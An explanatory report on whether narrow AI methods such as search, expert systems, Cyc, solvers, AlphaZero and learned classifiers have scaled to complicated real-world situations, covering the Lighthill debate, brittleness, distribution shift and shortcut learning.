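# Have narrow AI methods scaled to complicated real-world situations, and which problems are core to general intelligence?

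## What is claimed, and what "scaling up" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as reasoning, recognising objects, using language and making plans. Most systems the field has produced are narrow, meaning that each does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Since the 1970s, critics have said that the methods behind such systems work only on small or well-defined problems and fail in complicated situations. Other researchers reply that a science of intelligence advances by working on small problems.

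Both positions appear in an early report, *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971). It describes the typical theorem-proving program of the time, which drew conclusions from a stock of facts. Such a program did a presentable job on a simple problem with few facts, but ground to "an exponential stop" as researchers relaxed those restrictions. Minsky and Papert also defended their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which spent much of its time on scenes of toy blocks. They argued that in a new science, thoroughly understanding a few particular problems reveals phenomena that general speculation would miss.

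The factual question in this dispute is whether methods built for narrow tasks have gone on to work in complicated real situations. The question of priorities is which research problems are core to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and which are side issues. AGI means, roughly, a system that can handle many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

Research priorities depend on whether narrow methods carry over to complicated real-world situations. If they do, nearly any success counts as a step towards AGI. A stronger chess program, for example, is useful progress because researchers can extend its method to scheduling and later to running a warehouse. If they do not, twenty years of stronger chess programs may leave general intelligence about as far away as before, and researchers should work on whatever stopped the methods from spreading. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*,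 defends the pessimistic answer as the "core AGI hypothesis", which holds that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation differs in kind from building narrow ones. He adds that AI researchers are nowhere near a consensus on the point.

The dependence is only partial, though. A method can handle ever larger versions of its own task without becoming more general, and a failed method can still be useful if its failure shows researchers a problem they didn't know about.

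### From general aims to special purposes and back

AI started with general aims. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten people to work on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Their topics included language, concept formation and self-improving machines, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of them that summer. Early projects in this spirit, such as the General Problem Solver program, fell short of their goals. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang (2007) recounts that most of the field turned to special-purpose work on particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, after the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report on British AI research. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) revisited a lecture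 he had given in 1971 and judged the problem of generality almost as unsolved as ever.

Researchers still disagree about whether the turn was good for the field. Wang and Goertzel describe both views in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI. Supporters say AI became more rigorous as people built on existing theories and backed their claims with theorems and experiments. Critics, clearly including Wang and Goertzel, say the field broke into fragments that nobody knows how to put back together. Calls for general-purpose systems returned between about 2004 and 2007, when a small community of researchers adopted the name AGI for the field's original goal. After 2012, the successes of machine learning led large companies to return to that goal too.

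The methods in this history fall into two broad families, symbolic methods and machine learning. In the older, symbolic family, people write facts and rules in a formal notation, such as "block A is on block B" and "a block with something on top of it cannot move", and the program reasons by combining them. In machine learning, people instead supply examples, such as thousands of good and bad robot grasps, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit the examples.

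### The terms of the dispute

Narrow AI means a system or method built for one task or a small family of tasks, like the route finder in a phone. A practical sign of narrowness, according to Goertzel, is that when the task or its context changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram the system before it works as well as it did. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2011) gives two IBM systems as examples. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but could not apply that skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but to move its technology to healthcare, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and get people to score new data. Narrow tasks can still be hard, such as protein structure prediction, which the engineering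 association IEEE lists as narrow on its topic page *Artificial general intelligence*.

An everyday comparison for AGI is a capable new colleague who can learn the filing system and also cope with a burst pipe, but definitions differ beyond that. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", measured by ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for long-term storage of new memories. Both models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The ten abilities deliberately exclude motor skills, so a system could score 100% without being able to stack one block on another. Adams and colleagues start from a different goal, taken from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, of a general-purpose system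 that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay, including manual work. A system could therefore be an AGI by one of these definitions and fall well short of the other.

Wang lists other meanings of "general", ranging from solving every problem that humans can solve to solving every problem that a computer can solve in principle. Wang also notes that some researchers believe AGI already exists. No serious project aims at a system that succeeds at everything. Goertzel points out that any real system has limited time and memory, so it will learn some things far better than others, as people do.

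A toy problem is one that researchers have deliberately simplified to study a method or compare it with others. A learner driver who parks between cones in an empty car park is working on one. A microworld is a toy problem set in a small simulated world. The standard example in AI is a table of coloured blocks and an arm that moves one block at a time. Minsky and Papert used "microworld" more broadly, for any schematic model about which almost every statement would be false if applied to the real world. Their example is an engineer who assumes perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations give an absurd result, infinite resistance to disturbance at a certain frequency, and the engineer correctly concludes that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency.

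A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which allows different systems to be compared. Adams and colleagues warn that without a careful specification of the task and its surroundings, a team may give a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat or compare with a rival system. It is less clear what a good score implies about AGI. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, concluded that it may be fairly simple to recognise a finished human-level system, such as a robot that graduates from university, while measures of partial progress remain contested. This makes it hard to establish that a given success was a step towards AGI.

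A core problem is one that, on a given view, researchers must solve to reach general intelligence, and whose solution would be real progress towards it. Someone learning to swim, for example, must learn to breathe in the water but need not learn to dive from the high board. AI researchers don't agree on which problems are core. Minsky and Papert named as a central problem how to use simplified models inside larger systems without being misled by what is false in them. Much later, in an undated interview for Web of Stories, Minsky complained that most researchers had got stuck trying to build robots for everyday jobs. He said that computers had solved mathematical problems fit for very advanced students in 1961, but that there was still no robot with the general physical competence of a child of two or three. This gap equally supports the opposite conclusion, that researchers were right to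 focus on dexterity because it may be the part of intelligence they understand least.

### Four ways a situation becomes more complicated

A method scales up if it continues to work as situations become more complicated. A situation can become larger, with more elements; broader, with more kinds of task; less familiar, unlike anything the designers or the training data prepared the system for; or longer, with more steps that depend on earlier steps. This division is the report's own, made because the four changes tend to break methods for different reasons. It overlaps with a list of test conditions that Adams and colleagues expected to rule out most narrow approaches at the outset, including a complex environment of interacting objects, diverse and novel tasks, and an agent that runs continually for a long time. They adapted the list from the researchers Laird and Wray and added a requirement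 that the environment be open, so that the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Their list also has entries that these four categories don't separate out, such as other agents whose actions matter.

Take a robot arm that stacks three wooden cubes on a table, and make the situation larger by giving it ten. If it matters only which cube sits on which, and not where the stacks stand, three different cubes have 13 possible arrangements and ten have about 59 million. For *n* cubes the number is

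$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{k!}\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

where *k* is the number of stacks: put the cubes in a line in any order, cut the line into *k* pieces, and ignore the order of the pieces. A program that examines every arrangement is soon in trouble. A cruder program is fine. It puts all the cubes on the table and builds the wanted stacks from the bottom up, which takes fewer than two moves per cube however many cubes there are. But if the owner insists on the shortest possible sequence of moves, nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to stay fast as the cubes multiply. Whether size defeats a method therefore depends on the method and on what people ask of it, as well as on the size.

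Scaling up can also mean keeping the ten cubes but adding other kinds of work, such as folding a cloth, loading a dishwasher, or answering a question about what lies under the red cube. Each job may have a good program of its own, but every new job needs a new program, and it is hard to get them all to work together. Minsky and Papert admitted that each of their programs could do only one kind of thing, and that a new use generally meant major redesign. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers do not expect a general system to come from simply bundling special-purpose ones.

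A situation can be unfamiliar even when it is small and the task has not changed. Suppose a robot that stacks ten wooden cubes finds one of them replaced by a sponge of the same size and colour. A grip that suits wood crushes the sponge, and whatever the robot puts on top of it leans. Goertzel separates breadth from unfamiliarity in his account of language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. He held in 2023 that the models of that time covered a wider range of tasks than any individual human mind, but could not generalise to contexts very different from those found on the internet. He may have been wrong about the models, but a system could cover that many tasks and still fail in unfamiliar situations.

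Longer tasks fail more often because errors accumulate. Suppose the robot places a cube correctly 99 times in 100, independently each time, and cannot repair a mistake. It will finish a structure of ten placements about 90% of the time and a structure of 200 placements about 13% of the time, even though no single placement is harder.

Now suppose the robot has to tidy a stranger's house. It meets hundreds of objects, and its jobs range from washing up to telling rubbish from keepsakes. The work takes an afternoon, and a wet towel put away at two o'clock has spoiled the linen by four. A heap of paper on the floor might be litter or the owner's way of filing. All four changes have arrived together, so if the robot fails, its makers cannot tell from the failure alone which change caused it. Each change needs a different remedy, since a faster search through arrangements of cubes would not help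 the robot deal with the sponge. For the same reason, success with one change is weak evidence about the others. Deep Blue coped with the enormous number of positions in chess but could still only play chess.

Scaling up also requires that the method itself do the adapting. If engineers have to rebuild the robot for every new house, the method has not scaled up, even if many houses end up with robots. The first requirement Adams and colleagues list for an AGI design is that new tasks must not require reprogramming.

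### Scaling up and training scale

Recent writing on AI also uses "scaling" to mean training a model with more data and computation. Wang quotes OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, using it this way to describe GPT-4 as a milestone in "scaling up deep learning" (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). A clearer name for this is training scale, an input that a company can buy, whereas scaling up is a result that someone has to observe.

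Either can occur without the other. A chess network trained on ten times as many games has a greater training scale but still only plays chess. The crude stacking program handles any number of cubes with no training. Whether more training scale also produces systems that scale up to broader, less familiar or longer work is an empirical question, and people have made confident claims both ways. Wang notes that several large companies have presented their deep-learning results as steps towards AGI. Goertzel argued in 2023 that incrementally improving language models was not a workable route to human-level AGI with any realistically obtainable amount of computing.

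## Search and hand-written rules as problems grow

Many symbolic programs solve problems by search. The programmer describes the possible states of a problem, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, and the moves that lead from one state to another. The program then tries sequences of moves until it finds one that reaches the goal, or until it runs out of time and takes the best it has found. If each state offers about *b* moves (the branching factor), one move leads to *b* states and two moves lead to *b* × *b*. A search to depth *d*, meaning *d* moves ahead, arrives at about

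$$b^d$$

states. Because the depth is in the exponent, every extra step multiplies the work. This is a combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger.

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. A program that looks eight half-moves ahead, four by each player, faces 35⁸ final positions, or about 2.25 trillion. At a million positions a second it would need 26 days to choose one move.

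Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip most of those positions and still choose an equally good move. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. It starts to examine another and discovers that the opponent can reply by winning the queen for nothing. It can drop that move at once, because the opponent's other replies can't make it any better. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries things. If it always happens to try the best move first, it needs to examine only

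$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

final positions. For eight half-moves that is about 3 million, or three seconds' work.

Pruning roughly halves the exponent, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth. At sixteen half-moves, even perfect pruning leaves about 4.5 trillion positions, twice as many as a full search to eight. A computer a thousand times faster could extend the full search by about two half-moves and the perfectly pruned search by about four. Even with perfect pruning, a whole game of eighty half-moves would leave around 10⁶² positions. So chess programs stop at some depth and estimate who is winning, for instance by counting the pieces. Such an estimate is a heuristic, a rule that reduces the possibilities a program must examine but usually gives up the guarantee of a right answer.

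### Lighthill's argument

In July 1972 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, finished a survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which had to decide what research to fund. The council published it with several replies the following year, in a volume known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories and was harshest about general-purpose robots and problem solvers, but he offered one technical explanation for disappointments across the field, which was that researchers had failed to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. As a store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows explosively, and a general method has to search through those combinations.

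Theorem proving was Lighthill's clearest case. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers hoped to run the general proof procedures of mathematical logic on computers, but the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out any gains from faster machines. The programs that did work used what Lighthill called heuristics, meaning a large store of human experience with that type of problem. DENDRAL, for example, took data from a mass spectrometer and listed the possible structures of a molecule in order of plausibility. It did relatively well because its designers had put in detailed knowledge of how chemical structures affect mass spectra.

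Lighthill interpreted the history of computer chess the same way. After some twenty-five years, the best programs played like experienced amateurs in an English county club. They looked a few moves ahead and chose the line that scored best on a function people had built from their own knowledge of chess. "The intelligence contribution is human," he wrote, and the computer supplied speed and reliability. In his view, general problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems.

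He argued, in effect, that general methods fail because of the explosion, and that building in enough human knowledge to avoid it makes a method no longer general. If he was right, success in chess or chemistry gave no reason to expect success anywhere else.

### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made some researchers more hopeful. It carried on a typed conversation in English about coloured blocks and pyramids on a simulated table, and moved them with a simulated arm. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes its three main parts: a parser that worked out the grammar of a sentence, semantic routines that worked out what the words and phrases meant, and a deductive system that drew conclusions, planned actions and found answers.

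Earlier programs had mostly handled these jobs separately, but Winograd concentrated on how they interact. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean putting the pyramid on a block that is in the box, or taking the pyramid that is on the block and putting it in the box. SHRDLU checked the scene, found that only one reading made sense, and carried it out. Winograd also wrote much of its knowledge as small procedures that could call on one another, rather than as a list of facts. The program could also learn a new word from a user. Once told that a "steeple" was a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, it could build one on request.

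Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis but thought its methods would not extend to wider domains. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had barely sufficed for a slow conversation about a table top (Winograd gives 10 to 15 seconds per sentence). The table top was so restricted that the program could resolve ambiguities by logical proof. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to make this approach fail in a much wider world.

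In an example from Winograd's paper, Sam and Bill hope to treat the girls to a film, but they have no money. A reader knows that "they" means Sam and Bill, because the person who invites usually pays. Facts about blocks don't help with that sentence, and ordinary conversation depends on a vast number of facts like the one about who pays. The number of possible readings also grows quickly, since ten words with two senses each give 1,024 combinations. On the table top, the program could test a reading against a short list of facts, while in ordinary life a single test might take a long chain of reasoning. Winograd knew this, and he chose a tiny world because he thought it folly, at that stage, to try to give a program everything a person brings to a conversation.

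SHRDLU was less reliable than its published dialogue suggests, even within its blocks world. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), Winograd recalled that he had worked through that dialogue line by line. He said the program would probably have answered questions close to those in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it usable by other people. Lighthill was therefore arguing about whether SHRDLU would extend beyond the blocks world when it had not yet been shown to work reliably there.

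### What McCarthy and Sutherland replied

McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He said Lighthill had used the word "heuristic" oddly, since it usually means a device for reducing the explosion. McCarthy also thought Lighthill had misjudged which part of a chess program matters most. Experiments had shown that a program usually went wrong because it had not examined some line of play, and less often because it had misjudged a final position, so the procedures that choose what to examine mattered more than the scoring function.

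McCarthy also conceded that some people had briefly been over-optimistic about what general heuristics could do in theorem proving. He wrote that every now and then somebody invents a general scheme meant to handle any problem once a person adds the relevant knowledge, and that the inventors of the General Problem Solver and of PLANNER, one of the languages behind SHRDLU, had been mistaken about theirs. He still thought one such scheme would most likely prove adequate in the end. He also bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978, and lost when the international master David Levy beat the best program of that year.

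Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, wrote one of the replies published with Lighthill's survey. He thought it didn't matter that people had supplied the heuristics, because how to express and use such knowledge is itself a scientific question. But he agreed that no solution was in sight for making a program create its own heuristics. He added that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would limit the combinatorial explosion in a system with a very large store of knowledge.

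These replies show that Lighthill was wrong about what researchers knew, but they answer his dilemma less well, since a researcher can know about an obstacle for twenty years without getting past it. To answer it, researchers would need a program that works out good heuristics for a problem they have never studied. Such programs came much later. In the meantime, many researchers tried the other way out of the dilemma, which was to give their programs more knowledge.

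### Putting the knowledge in by hand

The hand-written programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on cases the programmer had not anticipated. Geffner (2018) recounts in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* that people naturally blamed the programs' lack of knowledge. Some narrowed the domain until they could write down everything relevant to it, which became the expert-systems approach. Others tried to write down commonsense knowledge.

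An expert system applies rules that its builders have collected from specialists. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, had several hundred rules for diagnosing serious bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. A typical rule was that if a bacterium had a certain shape, reacted a certain way to a stain and grew without oxygen, there was evidence of a given strength that it belonged to a particular group. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged the recommended treatments without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford medical faculty.

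Ten cases is a small sample, but the result is impressive for a program of that size and fits Lighthill's claim that detailed knowledge of a domain works. It isn't evidence of how MYCIN would handle cases outside its rules. In 1984 McCarthy wrote that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the disease long before then. MYCIN didn't represent the possibility that a patient could die during treatment. This kind of sudden failure, just outside the cases a system was designed for, is called brittleness.

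Rules also need upkeep. The Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to turn customers' orders into complete, working computer configurations, and it saved the company a lot of money. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers were changing roughly half of them every year as the products changed. A new rule can interfere with any of the old ones, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Most of those pairs don't interact, but the maintainers have to know which ones do. The company had designed every part XCON dealt with and could look up its specification, which isn't possible for everything in a hospital or a kitchen.

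#### The frame problem

Even with a complete set of facts, a program can have trouble reasoning about change, a difficulty that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as the frame problem. Suppose a program has stored the facts that the red cube is on the table and the blue cube is in the box, and it then moves the red cube. It cannot deduce by logic alone that the blue cube is still in the box, or still blue. In the simplest approach, a programmer has to write a separate statement for each action and each fact that the action doesn't change. A hundred actions and a thousand facts could require up to 100,000 such statements.

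A common remedy is to list only what each action changes and have the program assume that everything else stays the same. This works well for blocks on a table, where the designer can list every effect. It is less reliable in a house, where moving a wet towel also dampens whatever it is put down on. The remedy reduces the number of statements needed, but a person must still foresee the side effects.

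#### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in Austin, Texas, in 1984 to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked. His staff wrote facts and rules in a formal language, for instance that people who have died stay dead and that a glass of water held upside down will spill. Lenat hoped that this hand-written material would eventually give Cyc enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself.

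By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, by common estimates, and held around 30 million assertions. His company, Cycorp, sold applications to businesses, hospitals and government agencies. Cyc did not learn broadly by reading, and it did not lead to general intelligence.

It is hard to say exactly why, because Cycorp kept most of the system private and outsiders tested little of it. A supporter can still argue that the idea was sound and the execution poor. But nearly forty years of steady work is a fair trial by the standards of the field. In that time the number of assertions grew from thousands to tens of millions, yet Cyc never reached the expected point where it would begin to take over from its authors and acquire knowledge for itself.

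### Solvers that find their own heuristics

According to Geffner, the limits of hand-written programs had brought AI to an impasse by the 1980s. Researchers then moved from writing programs for ill-defined problems to designing algorithms for well-defined mathematical ones. One result was the solver, a program that accepts any problem stated in a certain mathematical form and computes a solution with no training. A solver is general within its class. Its designers don't know whether the next problem will concern parcels, microchips or blocks, so they can't build in knowledge of any of them. Regular competitions on shared problems eliminated ideas that seemed good but didn't work well.

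The purest case is the SAT (satisfiability) solver, which takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of values. A modern solver tries a value for one variable and works out which other values that forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a constraint that rules out that combination of choices in the rest of the search. A single contradiction can therefore eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

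In the early 1990s, solvers could handle formulas with a few hundred variables. By the late 2000s they routinely handled industrial problems with a million or more variables, such as checking the design of a chip. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver on an open question in mathematics. They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 could each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all had the same colour. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ colourings. Using the mathematicians' scheme for dividing up the problem, the solver showed in about two days on 800 processor cores that none of them works.

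Yet small formulas can defeat a solver. One such formula says that eleven pigeons fit into ten holes with no sharing. A child can see that this is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in resolution, the style of reasoning behind most SAT solvers, the shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. A solver can handle a million variables when the problem has structure it can exploit, as many problems that people care about do, but for other problems the search still grows exponentially.

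Planners, which are solvers for problems about action, bear more directly on Lighthill's complaint. He had written that a program searching from state to state needs stored human estimates of how near each state is to the goal. In the late 1990s, planners began to compute those estimates from the problem description alone. In the method Geffner explains, the planner first solves an easier problem in which nothing that has become true ever stops being true. Suppose block C is on block A, and the goal is to have A on B. In the easier problem, moving C to the table leaves it both on the table and on A. This is physically impossible, but because no step undoes another, the planner can work on each part of a goal separately. It quickly finds a two-step plan (move C, then move A) and uses two as its estimate of the distance to the goal in the real problem. The same procedure works for problems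 with parcels and trucks.

Another approach is to ignore states that offer nothing new. One search algorithm keeps a state only if some pair of facts is true together in it for the first time. With ten blocks there are 110 basic facts, such as "A is on B" or "nothing is on A", and they form about 6,000 pairs, so the search keeps at most about 6,000 of the 59 million possible arrangements. With twenty blocks, it keeps at most about 88,000 out of more than 300 billion billion. Geffner reports that this search still always finds the shortest way to put any one named block on another. It isn't guaranteed to find the shortest plan for a whole arrangement of blocks, which remains a hard problem, but extensions of the method were among the best planners available when he wrote.

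This answers half of Lighthill's dilemma. A program can limit the combinatorial explosion without human knowledge of the particular domain, but a person still has to state the problem in the solver's language.

### Search with learned estimates

A program can also learn its heuristics from experience. Lighthill had noted that nobody at the time thought learning programs could be applied to computer chess. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who is winning in a position and which moves are worth examining. A tree search uses both estimates to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the network towards what the search found, and the improved network guides the next search. Geffner describes this as learning by imitation, with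 a planner as a teacher that keeps improving.

DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of their 1,000 games. Its success with a thousandth of the search supports McCarthy's remark that choosing what to examine matters most. Lighthill's objection that the intelligence in a chess program comes from people's knowledge of chess also doesn't apply to AlphaZero. But people still supplied the exact rules, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each type of game.

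Formal proof is a harder test because the branching factor has no useful limit. At any point, a mathematician may introduce a definition or an intermediate claim that is not in the question. Lighthill had named theorem proving as an area where the combinatorial explosion had disappointed researchers. Recent systems use a language model to propose steps and a proof checker, usually Lean, to reject any that do not follow. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, proved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in this way, after people had translated them into Lean. It took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for three. On the 2025 problems, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each reached formal proofs of five out of six. In January 2026, Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 together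 produced a formal proof that settled one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

General logic with blind search had failed at such problems, so this is real progress against the explosion. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to symbolic methods. The checker is entirely symbolic and lets a system try thousands of bad ideas without accepting any, but the ideas that work come from a network trained on a great deal of human mathematics. The checker also guarantees only that the proof fits the formal statement, and people have sometimes found that this statement was not what the mathematician meant to ask.

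### Which kinds of growth symbolic methods survived

Symbolic methods have handled larger problems much better than Lighthill expected, provided the problem has structure to exploit. They also handle problems that take many steps, because errors don't accumulate inside an exact model as they do for a robot arm that drops one cube in a hundred. A correct plan of 200 steps is therefore as sound as a correct plan of ten. The proof about coloured numbers, for example, filled some 200 terabytes.

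When a program can see only part of its world, it can make a plan based on an optimistic guess, follow the plan until an observation contradicts the guess, and then plan again. Geffner reports that a planner that works this way quickly solves Wumpus on 15 by 15 boards. In Wumpus, an agent must find gold on a grid while avoiding unseen pits and a monster. The planner does not solve every game of Minesweeper, where even working out what follows from the visible numbers can be very hard.

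The evidence on breadth is more mixed. Geffner describes a planner that played Atari video games about as well as DQN, a well-known learning system, with no training and about half a second of computation per move. It used the same algorithm for every game, but it needed a simulator of each game to try out moves, and no such simulator exists for a household. A solver can be reused across jobs, but for each new kind of job someone must first decide which objects, facts and actions matter and write them down.

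These methods have done worst in unfamiliar situations. A planner handles a new arrangement of blocks without any experience of it, which a learned system may fail to do. But if its description lists a sponge as a wooden cube, it will plan correctly for the description and not for the real object, much as MYCIN did for the patient with cholera. Geffner considers it an open challenge to learn such descriptions, including which variables belong in them, from a stream of actions and partial observations.

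## Learned systems when the world differs from their training data

A planner works from a description that a person has written. Machine learning replaces much of that description with examples. To build a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, people collect examples marked with the right answers, such as thousands of skin photographs labeled "cancer" or "harmless". A neural network turns the pixels of each photograph into a score for each category through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, start out random, so its first answers are worthless. The training procedure measures the error on a batch of photographs, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of these steps, the network classifies most of the training photographs correctly,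 even though nobody has written a description of what cancer looks like.

A large network could do this by memorising the photographs, so developers hold some examples back and test it on those. Let *P* stand for the source of the data, meaning all the kinds of case it contains and how often each occurs. The expected error of a classifier *f* on that source is

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

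where *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer, ℓ is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, and 𝔼 is the average over random cases from *P*. The test score is a good estimate of this. With 10,000 random test cases, chance alone rarely moves it by more than one percentage point. But a clinic that uses the classifier has its own patients and its own camera, so its cases come from a different source, *Q*, and what matters there is

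$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

A test on examples from *P* doesn't measure this. The difference between *P* and *Q* is called distribution shift.

Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of the test data, it scores 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97%. In a specialist hospital where they make up 30%, it scores 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.60, or about 87%. It now makes about four times as many mistakes, although its accuracy on each kind of case is the same.

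### A change in the mix of cases

A developer who knows the accuracy on each kind of case and the new proportions can predict a drop like this one, but often nobody knows which differences between cases matter. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that even a very small change in how people collect the data can lower accuracy. ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and a neural network's success on it in 2012 started the present wave of deep learning. The team repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs, taking images from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the original instructions for checking them. Every classifier's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The best one fell from 83% to 72%, a loss the team equated with about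 five years of progress.

The classifiers ranked almost the same on the new images as on the old ones, and each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had just spent years tuning their classifiers to the old test images, the newest classifiers should have gained little on the new images. The progress was real, even though the old scores overstated how well the classifiers would do on fresh images.

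Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to which photographs passed their checks. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when they kept only the images that the most workers recognised as showing the category, but 12 points lower when they tried to match the original images' recognition rates. All these images had correct labels. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that much of the drop came from a statistical error. Each recognition rate was estimated from only a few workers' answers, so images that seemed to match the originals were often harder. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the initial 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. That makes the classifiers look less fragile, but it also means that a careful team made a test much harder without noticing.

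### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what people want the classifier to detect. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. A network that ignored the ink would score worse on a test drawn from the same data, but the ink is useless for a patient whom no doctor has examined yet. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's failures come from learning shortcuts, and that animals and students may learn them too.

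The Covid-19 pandemic produced many examples. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for studies from 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose the disease or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and reviewed the 62 that passed a quality check. None of the 62 described a model of potential clinical use. Children rarely had Covid, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*, and if the healthy images come from children and the Covid images from adults, a model can score well by telling children from adults. According to VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis*, some teams also combined data from overlapping collections,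 which produced duplicate images. A duplicate can end up in both the training data and the test data.

Much of this research was hasty, so it is weak evidence of what careful developers could have achieved. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found a more troubling problem. In its experiments, models built in the usual way got most of their performance from shortcuts, largely because the positive and negative images had come from separate sources, so anything that identified an image's source also revealed its label. But shortcuts also appeared with better-collected data, and some of them worked on images from outside hospitals. A developer could therefore miss the problem even after running the recommended test on another hospital's images.

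### Underspecification

In the ink-mark example, relying on the wrong cue improves a classifier's score. In other cases, a classifier that used the right cues would score just as well as one that used the wrong ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. The training process could return many classifiers that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere.

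They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.25 a day whether β is 0.5 and *D* is 4, or β is 0.35 and *D* is 10. Early data therefore fit both versions equally well, and more data from the same weeks would barely help to tell them apart. Yet about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and about 36% in the second.

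D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition by training 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, identical except for the random numbers used in training. The copies scored an average of 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetic patients. These networks varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two networks whose probabilities were almost equally reliable for the familiar cameras differed markedly in reliability for the new one.

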